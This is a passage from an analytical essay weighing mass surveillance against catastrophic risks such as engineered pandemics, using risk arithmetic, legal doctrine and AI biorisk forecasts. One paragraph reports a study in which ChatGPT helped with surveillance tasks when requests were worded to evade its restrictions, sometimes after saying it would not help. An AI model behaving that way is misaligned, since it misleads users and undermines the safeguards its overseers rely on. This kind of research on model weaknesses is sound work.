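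The regimes of the twentieth century did neither. Hitler's fell because he lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened because of succession, which Caplan regards as the main weakness of totalitarian rule. Stalin and Mao stayed secure even while millions starved, but their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent such comparisons by cutting itself off, but then it would fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without that danger because it would have no rivals.

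Caplan thinks better surveillance is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". After Stalin, the Soviet government kept a whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without a camera in every home. The main danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic inside the ruling party who may one day lead it. Caplan therefore worries more about brain scans that could expose sceptics, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

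This is a serious problem for the simple version of the argument, though surveillance could still matter in two ways. First, Caplan was thinking of cameras that show what people do. Software that has read an official's private messages for twenty years might detect doubts he has never voiced in public, which is close to what Caplan feared from brain scans. Second, universal surveillance would have to cover every country, as Bostrom points out, and that probably requires much stronger global governance. Caplan considers world government the most dangerous political development. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one.

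Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan agrees that a world government would begin democratically, but he worries that if it later decayed, no free country would be left outside it.

On this account, fear of other catastrophes makes totalitarianism more likely. Totalitarian movements have always held that the world faces a grave evil and that defeating it justifies great sacrifices, and Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of doom could bring about a world government. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without drastic action. But totalitarian regimes are bad at noticing disasters, because officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. A surveillance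 state might therefore stop a lone attacker but miss an accident in its own laboratory. Such regimes can still deal very effectively with a problem they take seriously, as Stalin's rapid development of nuclear weapons shows.

### Comparing the two risks

Suppose the yearly chance of a civilisational catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, and a surveillance system adds a yearly chance of 0.05 per cent that the country, or the world, falls into a lasting tyranny. Over 50 years these small risks accumulate:

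1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

1 − 0.9995⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5 per cent

The benefit of the surveillance system is only the part of the catastrophic risk that it removes, so the fact that the catastrophe is about twice as likely as the tyranny is not enough by itself to favour surveillance.

| Share of the catastrophe risk removed | Fall in the 50-year catastrophe risk | Rise in the 50-year tyranny risk | The system is worth having if tyranny is less than |
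|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9 points | 2.5 points | 2 times as bad as the catastrophe |
| Half | 2.4 points | 2.5 points | About as bad |
| A quarter | 1.2 points | 2.5 points | Half as bad |
| A tenth | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | A fifth as bad |

If the system halves the risk of catastrophe, the two changes almost cancel out, and the decision depends on which outcome is worse. That depends largely on how long the tyranny lasts. If 1.2 billion people died, each with 40 years left to live, 48 billion years of life would be lost. A world tyranny that made every year of life a tenth worse for 8 billion people would do damage equivalent to 800 million lost years annually. It would match the catastrophe after 60 years and be ten times as bad after 600. A tyranny in one country with 1 per cent of the world's population would need 6,000 years to do as much harm as the catastrophe. Caplan suggests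 that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

These sums include people not yet born when the tyranny begins, though some philosophers would dispute including them. They also leave out any other losses from a collapse of civilisation.

The probabilities are even less certain. Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.005 per cent a year, a tenth of the figure above. At that rate, a system that halved the catastrophe risk would be worth having unless tyranny was more than nine times as bad as the catastrophe. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent a year, it would be worth having only if tyranny was less than about a ninth as bad. I know of no evidence that would make either rate unreasonable.

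Caplan answers that rough numbers are better than none, because people can use them to see where they disagree and how new evidence should change their minds. That seems fair, but a government should not justify a policy with a result that reverses when one reasonable guess is replaced by another.

### An architecture awaiting misuse

Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more practical version of the argument in a June 2014 debate collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. J. Edgar Hoover, the longtime FBI director, was willing to spy on political opponents almost without limit, but each operation took time and money, and bugging one of Martin Luther King's hotel rooms did not make the next one easier to bug. A surveillance system built into the network does not have this limit. If it can collect the inboxes of foreigners who visit jihadist websites,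 it can probably do the same to Americans who use a political forum after a small change to its code.

Sanchez therefore thinks people should judge these systems as they judge biological weapons, by asking whether misuse would do so much harm that any response would come too late. Current good behaviour does not settle that question.

Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution replied that he does not rush home to guard his door because the police in Washington own battering rams, since the law forbids them to break in without cause and oversight makes sure they obey. Carrie Cordero, a law professor at Georgetown, argued that turning the National Security Agency against domestic dissent would take either a vast conspiracy or complete incompetence by everyone from its operators to the judges.

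The history of the agency's phone records programme counts against some of this confidence. A surveillance court found in 2009 that the agency had "frequently and systematically" broken the rules for searching the records, and officials admitted that the programme had never worked as they had described it to the court. This happened without anyone conspiring to bring it about. However, these were failures to follow rules about terrorism searches, which is very different from suppressing the opposition.

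Sanchez also answers that in a panic, rules can change much faster than technical architectures, as they did after September 2001. A battering ram breaks down one door at a time, in public. He would rather preserve points where the government needs an outsider's cooperation. In the United States, a phone company's lawyers normally review a wiretap order before its technicians carry it out. Vodafone revealed that six countries required direct access to its network, so officials there could add any number of taps without the company knowing. Even if the formal rules were the same in both kinds of country, officials with direct access could break them unnoticed far more easily.

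### Function creep

Function creep, the reuse of a power or data set for new purposes, extends beyond phone records. In 2008 officials from Poole council, in southern England, followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. They relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which many people associated with terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful. The Act had always covered ordinary crime too, so Parliament's broad drafting was as much to blame as the council.

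Singapore's experience involved a threat closer to a catastrophic one, the coronavirus pandemic. When the government introduced its TraceTogether app in 2020, it promised to use the data only for contact tracing. Less than a year later, in January 2021, it told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already used it in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament restricted police use to serious crimes.

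In the United States the change has been broader and slower. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) describes how a shift from individual wiretaps to mass collection began as a defence against terrorism and has since reached everyday policing. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses mass surveillance to find immigrants and watch protesters. Local sheriffs use phone location data and privately run cameras that read number plates. The director of the FBI has confirmed to Congress that the bureau buys information about Americans from data brokers. According to Sanchez, the National Security Agency reportedly recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas to help fight the drug trade.

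Some of this would probably have happened without the September attacks, since companies collect location data and number plates for their own reasons. The method spread more often than any particular legal power did. None of these cases comes close to tyranny, and courts or legislatures corrected several of them. They are good evidence that promises to use data for one purpose tend to weaken once the data exists, but they do little to support any particular estimate of the yearly probability of totalitarianism.

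### Chilling effects

The evidence that surveillance chills lawful behaviour comes mostly from the period after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013.

The writers' organisation PEN American Center surveyed about 520 American writers that autumn. Some 28 per cent said they had cut back on or avoided social media, 24 per cent had avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails, and 16 per cent had avoided writing or speaking about a subject. These numbers are substantial, but they are self-reported, and the writers who cared most about surveillance may have been the most likely to reply. In a lawsuit over the phone records programme, 22 civil society groups swore that they had seen calls decline and members grow more anxious, as Sanchez notes, though the groups had an obvious interest in the outcome.

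*Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about a fifth after the disclosures. This is stronger evidence than a survey because it doesn't rely on people's reports of their own behaviour. But interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and reading an encyclopedia is only loosely connected with political opposition.

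Both studies also measure the effect of *learning* about surveillance. A secret programme has no chilling effect until someone exposes it, but people forced to wear cameras around their necks would always know they were being watched. If phone records and internet monitoring were enough to change what people read, Bostrom's imagined system might deter much ordinary political activity. It might also deter a laboratory technician from reporting a dangerous accident, which would increase one of the risks the system was meant to reduce.

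### When software replaces the analysts

Bostrom noted that the number of people a state could watch used to be limited by how many analysts it had. In a hypothetical country of 60 million people where one analyst can follow ten people at a time, watching everyone around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 18 million analysts. If software did the watching and flagged one person in 10,000 each day, 300 analysts could review the 6,000 resulting cases at 20 cases a day each.

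Automation had begun to remove this limit well before modern AI. Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010) quotes a phone company manager whose web tool for locating phones had received 8 million police requests in about a year, more than his team could have processed by hand. But somebody still had to decide which phones to locate and what the results meant.

Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the National Security Agency had more data than it could handle when he helped report Snowden's disclosures. London is full of cameras, but nobody watches most of the footage. Ball argues that language models can now combine such sources and analyse them in real time, so only policy and budgets stand in the way of pervasive surveillance.

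It is hard to know how far intelligence agencies have gone in using AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a report published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that they appear to use it to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. The software can probably analyse people's attitudes, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets. The group inferred much of this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements, so its findings are better evidence of what agencies want than of how well the tools work. The report also found that British rules on AI often exempt the intelligence agencies.

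The agencies have reasons to go further. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a study of how to present such analysis to British decision-makers, warns that refusing to use AI could breach the principle that an intelligence assessment should cover all relevant information. In 2023, British agencies were also lobbying for looser rules on training AI with large sets of personal data (Davies and Defer, 2023, *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training*). Parliament relaxed some rules on such datasets the following year.

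The necessary expertise is also becoming easier to get. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 110 requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven kinds of task, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing surveillance software. They read every answer themselves. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 worded to get around its restrictions. Sometimes it said it would not help and then gave instructions anyway.

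Those rates come from one system and one set of requests, some of which an engineer might make for a legitimate reason. A large intelligence service would hardly need the help, but it matters more to a local police force or a poor government that could not previously hire the specialists. The researchers mention accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. OpenAI linked the accounts to China and banned them in February 2025.

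Analysts and engineers were also a kind of safeguard. When a surveillance system needs thousands of employees, any of them might object, as Snowden did. If 300 loyal people can run it, a ruler has fewer potential whistleblowers to worry about. Surveillance then comes closer to solving the problem Caplan thought it left untouched, which is that sceptics can hide inside the regime.

### A supplier that refused

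The companies that provide the AI may still be able to object. The AI developer Anthropic did so in a 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic refused, and in March he declared its products a supply chain risk.

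Courts have split over the department's two designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed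 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

None of these rulings decides whether mass surveillance is proportionate. The dispute matters here because the two sides disagreed about whether the law is a sufficient limit. The department's position that private companies should not restrict the military has some democratic force, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the law permits a good deal of surveillance when agencies can buy personal data without a warrant, and it can change after an attack. A company's refusal is also a fairly weak safeguard, because the government can punish the company or buy a model from another one.

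### Would a calmer system be safer?

The earlier figures allow a rough test of Bostrom's suggestion that a surveillance system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. If the system built in calm times adds 0.05 per cent a year to the risk of tyranny, it adds 2.5 per cent over 50 years. If only a civilisational catastrophe would cause a panic, the chance of a panic over the same period is 4.9 per cent. Building the system in calm times is then safer only if at least half of all panics would end in lasting tyranny, which seems a high proportion.

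Smaller attacks can also cause panics, however. If the yearly chance of an attack frightening enough to cause one was 2 per cent, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 64 per cent. Building the system in calm times would then be safer if just 4 per cent of panics led to tyranny. This makes Bostrom's suggestion more plausible than it first appears, but the calculation assumes that having this system would prevent a government from building one in a panic. A frightened government might remove the limits from the system it already had, much as the Bush administration bypassed existing law after September 2001.

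### The record of the democracies

The most common reply is that many democracies have held strong surveillance powers for decades without becoming tyrannies. Britain and Sweden intercept communications in bulk, and France has kept records about nearly everyone, yet all three remain democracies, so any prediction that such powers would soon end democracy was wrong. Ball himself concedes that the world was largely indifferent to the Snowden disclosures, and that life in London goes on much as before despite the cameras.

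This is good evidence against a large risk but weak evidence against a small one. Suppose 20 democracies had used such powers for 25 years each, a combined 500 years, without a single collapse into tyranny. A standard statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of years observed to estimate the highest plausible yearly risk. Here that is 0.6 per cent, twelve times the figure in the comparison above. Ruling out a risk of 0.05 per cent would take 6,000 combined years without a collapse. Most of the existing record also comes from a time when governments could not analyse what they collected.

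A better reply is that tyrants have usually taken power first and built their surveillance afterwards. Stalin did not inherit a system for watching everyone, and he managed without one. If a determined dictator can build the surveillance he needs, refusing to build it now protects people less than the critics suppose. It would still give them some protection, because a new ruler would need time to recruit engineers and install equipment, and his opponents could use that time to organise. Ćirković fears that expanding surveillance could lead to totalitarianism, but accepts that something like Bostrom's Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

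## How much certainty about a catastrophic threat is required

Nobody can measure the yearly risk of a lasting tyranny, and the catastrophes that surveillance might prevent are no easier to estimate. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no engineered pandemic has ever killed a billion people. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the democracies, 80 years without a man-made disaster on that scale rules out a yearly risk above about 4 per cent. The risk could be anywhere below that, and for much of those 80 years few people could have engineered a virus. Any estimate of the probability is therefore a judgement, and informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred.

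### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough harm can outweigh any doubt, someone who invents a threat can justify anything by making the threat bigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would lose one happy day and gain an expected 100, and because he always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet. His doubt doesn't protect him because the mugger sets the reward after hearing the probability.

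Under the expected-harm rule, an official could justify surveillance against a very unlikely threat by counting more potential victims. Suppose a surveillance programme does as much harm each year as 1,000 deaths and would halve the risk of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the rule permits the programme if the yearly risk of extinction is at least one in 4 million, so a judge who thinks the risk is one in a billion would refuse it. But the official can also count future generations. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10 quadrillion future lives, and if those count, a yearly risk of one in 5 trillion is enough.

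The problem is much worse for a government that counts people who do not exist yet. If only living people count, the possible harm is limited, and a judge who is sceptical enough about the threat can always refuse the surveillance power. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes that limit without appealing to magic. In its example, the mugger gets a free pint from a man in a pub by making plausible claims about humanity's long-term future.

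### Accepting the result, or ignoring small chances

Some philosophers accept that Pascal should pay the mugger. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are worse. Suppose a programme certain to save 1,000 lives justifies some intrusion. A 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives seems to justify it too, and so does a 98 per cent chance of saving 100,000. If each step cuts the probability by 1 per cent of its value and multiplies the lives by ten, the chance falls below one in a million after about 1,400 steps. Anyone who rejects the intrusion at that point has to say which step was the mistake. By then the number of lives is far larger than the universe could hold, so governments have a reason to set the case aside, even if philosophers still have to answer it as a hypothetical.

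An alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of about one in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about it. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed one in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's cut-off excludes the earlier example of a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a billion deaths, while Monton's counts it in full.

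Whether a threat meets any cut-off also depends on the period over which officials measure the risk and on how they group threats. A danger with a yearly chance of one in 20,000 is below Buffon's cut-off, but its chance over a decade is about one in 2,000, which is above it. A government could therefore move a threat above or below the cut-off by choosing the period. The cut-off would need a fixed period and a fixed way of grouping threats, and it is hard to see what would make one choice correct.

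### Asking for more evidence

Pascal's first defence against the mugger is better than his final one. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of repaying ten times the wallet's value, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times its value, because he doubts the man has that much money. Larger claims often deserve more doubt, and an official who raises the predicted death toll without offering new evidence should lose some credibility.

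Scepticism about catastrophic threats can go too far. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* points out that someone who gives every claim of vast impact an almost infinitesimal probability must go on disbelieving such a claim even after seeing overwhelming evidence for it. A court that dismissed all talk of civilisational threats as fantasy would make this mistake.

Legal rules that demand stronger evidence for graver intrusions avoid Pascal's mugging, the problem that a large enough threatened harm can seem to justify almost any measure, however unlikely the harm is. Alexy's second law of balancing and the German requirement of a specific danger both work this way. Neither requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is in general, but both require some evidence that the particular threat is real before they allow a serious intrusion. The drawback is that the first convincing evidence may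 come too late to act on.

### Precaution against the threat and against the surveillance

Under a precautionary rule, a government acts against a serious danger without waiting for proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later sat on the panel that reviewed US surveillance for President Barack Obama in 2013, objects to strong versions of the rule. He argues that almost every policy, including doing nothing, carries some serious risk, so a rule against taking such risks would forbid almost everything. The rule seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks.

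Sunstein applied this to surveillance in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016). Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly said after September 2001 that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Treating a one per cent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by 100. People who would forbid a surveillance programme because a future government might abuse it often reason the same way about a different worst case. Anyone who accepts Cheney's reasoning about nuclear terrorism would find it hard to explain why it should not also apply to a one per cent chance of tyranny.

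Sunstein does defend a narrower kind of precaution in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Officials should weigh expected harms when they can estimate probabilities even roughly, perhaps with an extra margin for very large losses because societies recover badly from them. If they cannot estimate probabilities, it may be reasonable to eliminate the worst possible outcome, provided that doing so does not sacrifice too much or create a comparable danger. A vaccine stockpile easily meets that condition because the worst it is likely to do is waste money, but universal surveillance probably does not if Caplan is even roughly right about totalitarian world government.

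He also describes what he calls probability neglect, in which people respond to a vivid, frightening outcome and hardly notice its odds. He relies partly on an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a one per cent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18, a difference much more in line with the odds.

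A hypothetical shock in a laboratory is very different from a pandemic, but the result supports the worry about *Dennis*, where the judges considered the gravity of revolution but barely considered its likelihood. Vividness could also distort judgments about the dangers of surveillance, since a camera in every bedroom may be as vivid an image as a plague. Dangers that nobody can picture tend to be ignored.

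### What forecasters think

The most detailed estimates for a large man-made threat concern whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will help people cause epidemics. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put the question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. They asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how the chance would change under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these medians for the experts:

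| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, with protected AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4 per cent |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A later survey suggests that the experts' real estimate was not 1.5 per cent, although o3's result might seem to imply that it was.

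Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three tasks were completed by 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet and 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI models from summer 2025, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecaster had predicted 12 per cent for the internet-only group and 27 per cent for the group with AI. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, while the practised forecasters predicted 8 and 16.

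The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. Among the 65 people who answered a second time, the trial's result lowered the median only to 0.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two panels differed and the second question also covered outbreaks causing at least $1 trillion in damage. Still, people do not seem to follow their own conditional forecasts very closely.

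The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed after they saw the trial and each other's answers. This may be because they learned something, or only because people dislike disagreeing with the group.

### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

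Expert opinion on AI and biological risk has moved quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence then available did not support popular concerns. By June 2025, OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach its high-risk category for helping people with little scientific training create biological threats (Fortune, 2025).

Britain's AI Security Institute then found that AI models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions. Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices* that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory. Writing a good protocol is easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the gap between this finding and Active Site's. Active Site's study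 also used models that are now more than a year old.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed assessments of any AI developer. Its September 2026 report on its Claude Mythos 5.1 model uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophe, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold, so it treats the model as if it does. It judges the remaining risk low but not negligible with its safeguards in place. It concludes that the model does not reach the higher threshold.

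The evidence was mixed. The model scored 0.58 on the virology test, against an expert average of 0.22. But biologists who tried to plan attacks with it gave it a median usefulness rating of 2 out of 4. Of three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. It tended to present guesses as facts, and users without expertise were more likely to carry its errors forward. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the decision about new weapons "much less clear" than before.

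Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the November successor stays below the higher threshold, but describes such decisions as "a function of vibes". He wants the company to say in advance what result would change its mind. One reason this is difficult, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, is that dangerous capability will probably emerge gradually, without a single clear line. Governments have no settled method either. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps.

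### What these figures can support

The forecasts are good enough to show that the threat is not imaginary. A court could reasonably regard them as plausible premises in Alexy's sense, which have a weight of 1/2 in his formula. Preventing an epidemic is also a legitimate aim.

They can also roughly indicate how much intrusion the expected-harm rule would allow. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgements to estimate that if AI helped many more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If surveillance halved a 1 per cent risk, it would save about 7,000 expected lives a year, worth $70 billion at the earlier $10 million each.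 If it had to cover all 8 billion people, the rule would allow an intrusion valued at just under $9 a person per year. For a risk of 0.005 per cent, the sceptical end of the other survey, the figure would be about 4 cents.

Few people would wear a camera for $9 a year, but that does not settle the matter, because none of these estimates is about civilisational devastation. An epidemic with 1.2 billion deaths is 12,000 times larger than one with 100,000. Estimating the probability of the larger from that of the smaller requires an assumption about how quickly the odds fall as the death toll rises. If a tenfold larger epidemic is a tenth as likely, a 0.3 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths implies about a one-in-4-million chance of 1.2 billion. If it is about a third as likely, the chance is roughly one in 37,000. No survey described here shows which assumption is more accurate, and the choice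 changes the permissible intrusion about a hundredfold.

The forecasts by Parry and colleagues also include accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, which surveillance of would-be attackers would not prevent. They do not estimate how much of the risk surveillance would remove. The only measures in the table that lower the risk are safeguards on AI models and DNA orders. In a proportionality test, the forecasts are therefore relevant to the aim and to one side of the final balance, but they cannot show that surveillance is suitable or necessary.

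Tying a legal power to an AI company's own danger threshold would also be risky because the company can change the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's higher threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons, and now covers only AI that can replace scarce experts. The company may have had good reasons, but if a surveillance law had referred to that threshold, a private firm would have changed the law's reach.

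### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Governments usually keep evidence secret to protect informants and methods. Evidence about biological threats can be sensitive for another reason, which is that explaining why an attack would work may help someone carry it out. A judge who wanted to justify a surveillance order fully might have to publish some of the instructions for an attack.

People deciding whether to publish sensitive information have reached different conclusions. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams of scientists to withhold details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets, then supported publication of revised papers a few months later. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes how AI lets people with little training match or beat experts on biology tasks, and defends publication by arguing that hiding this would leave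 the people responsible for safeguards uninformed. Anthropic left one incident out of its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web quotes criticism from Claude, which the company had asked to review the draft, that the report could have included an abstracted version.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. Only insiders could have noticed the gap, and they took eleven months to find it. A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

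Courts have sometimes accepted secrecy too readily. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government said the report had to be withheld to protect secret equipment on board, and the US Supreme Court agreed without reading it. The report became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance but revealed little or nothing about the equipment. A later court refused to find that officials had lied, but a judge who read the report in private in 1953 could have asked whether it needed to be secret.

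In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about terrorism suspects detained without trial, the Strasbourg court accepted that a security-cleared lawyer can partly remedy the use of secret evidence by challenging it on a suspect's behalf, as long as the suspect learns enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. Bulk surveillance has no individual suspect to give instructions, so the lawyer would have to represent the public. She could still bring in a security-cleared virologist and ask whether the government's case would hold if its estimate of the threat's probability were ten times too high.

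### When officials have been wrong

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The agencies' claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made it up. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

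The American commission and Chilcot identified different faults, which call for different checks. The commission blamed poor sources and poor reasoning more than political pressure. An independent analyst with full access might have caught those errors. Chilcot objected that doubts recorded in the files did not reach the public. Requiring governments to show judges the original assessments, including dissents, would help with this second fault.

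Intelligence services have also missed real threats. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons in breach of a treaty it had signed, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war found a nuclear programme much further advanced than expected, and that embarrassment probably made analysts readier to believe the worst in 2002. Because intelligence services err in both directions, a court would be wrong to divide every official estimate by ten. It would be better to require a numerical estimate, keep it on file and later compare it with what happened. This comparison works for predictions about the next year or two, such as whether a group will obtain a certain material, but not for a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

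### What evidence would move each position

| Position | Evidence that would support more surveillance | Evidence that would support less |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance grows with expected harm | A higher probability or death toll, or proof that surveillance removes more of the risk | Lower estimates of any of these |
| Extreme emergencies change the rules | Signs that an extreme danger is close | Years of renewals with no new facts |
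| Specific evidence is always necessary | Facts pointing to an attack in preparation | An innocent explanation of those facts |
| Safeguards matter most | Proof that reviewers test official claims and that officials obey the rules | Breaches, or reviewers who never refuse |
| Mass surveillance is itself a catastrophic risk | Proof that a system is very hard to turn against opponents | Signs that the system would outlast free elections |

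Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance would be strengthened most if someone demonstrated that ordinary people could cause mass destruction with materials nobody can control. It would be weakened most if someone developed a cheap and reliable defence.

Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median estimate of the outbreak risk of 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the tasks in a repeat of Active Site's trial, and 1.3 per cent if half did. The expected-harm view would permit roughly four times as much intrusion in the second case. A German court would still ask who was preparing an attack, and Walzer would ask how soon it was coming.

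*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company blocked these uses. Five cases barely change an estimate of the yearly risk to a billion people, but they are the kind of individual facts that German judges look for. Because they concern particular users of one service, they are a reason to investigate those users and not the whole population.

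## Whether broad surveillance can find rare attackers

Even a reliable forecast of an attack does not establish that surveillance would stop it. Whether it would is a question for the suitability step of the proportionality test, which a measure passes if it advances its aim at all. Few surveillance systems fail this step, because most would eventually catch someone. But how often a system finds real attackers also determines how much protection a court can count in its favour at the balancing stage.

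### Sixty plotters among sixty million people

Suppose a country of 60 million people contains 60 plotters. Software monitors everyone's data and flags people who look dangerous. It flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 59,999,940 | About 60,000 | About 59.94 million |

Only about one in a thousand people the software flags is a plotter. The software is rarely wrong about any one person, but innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of plotters in the population.

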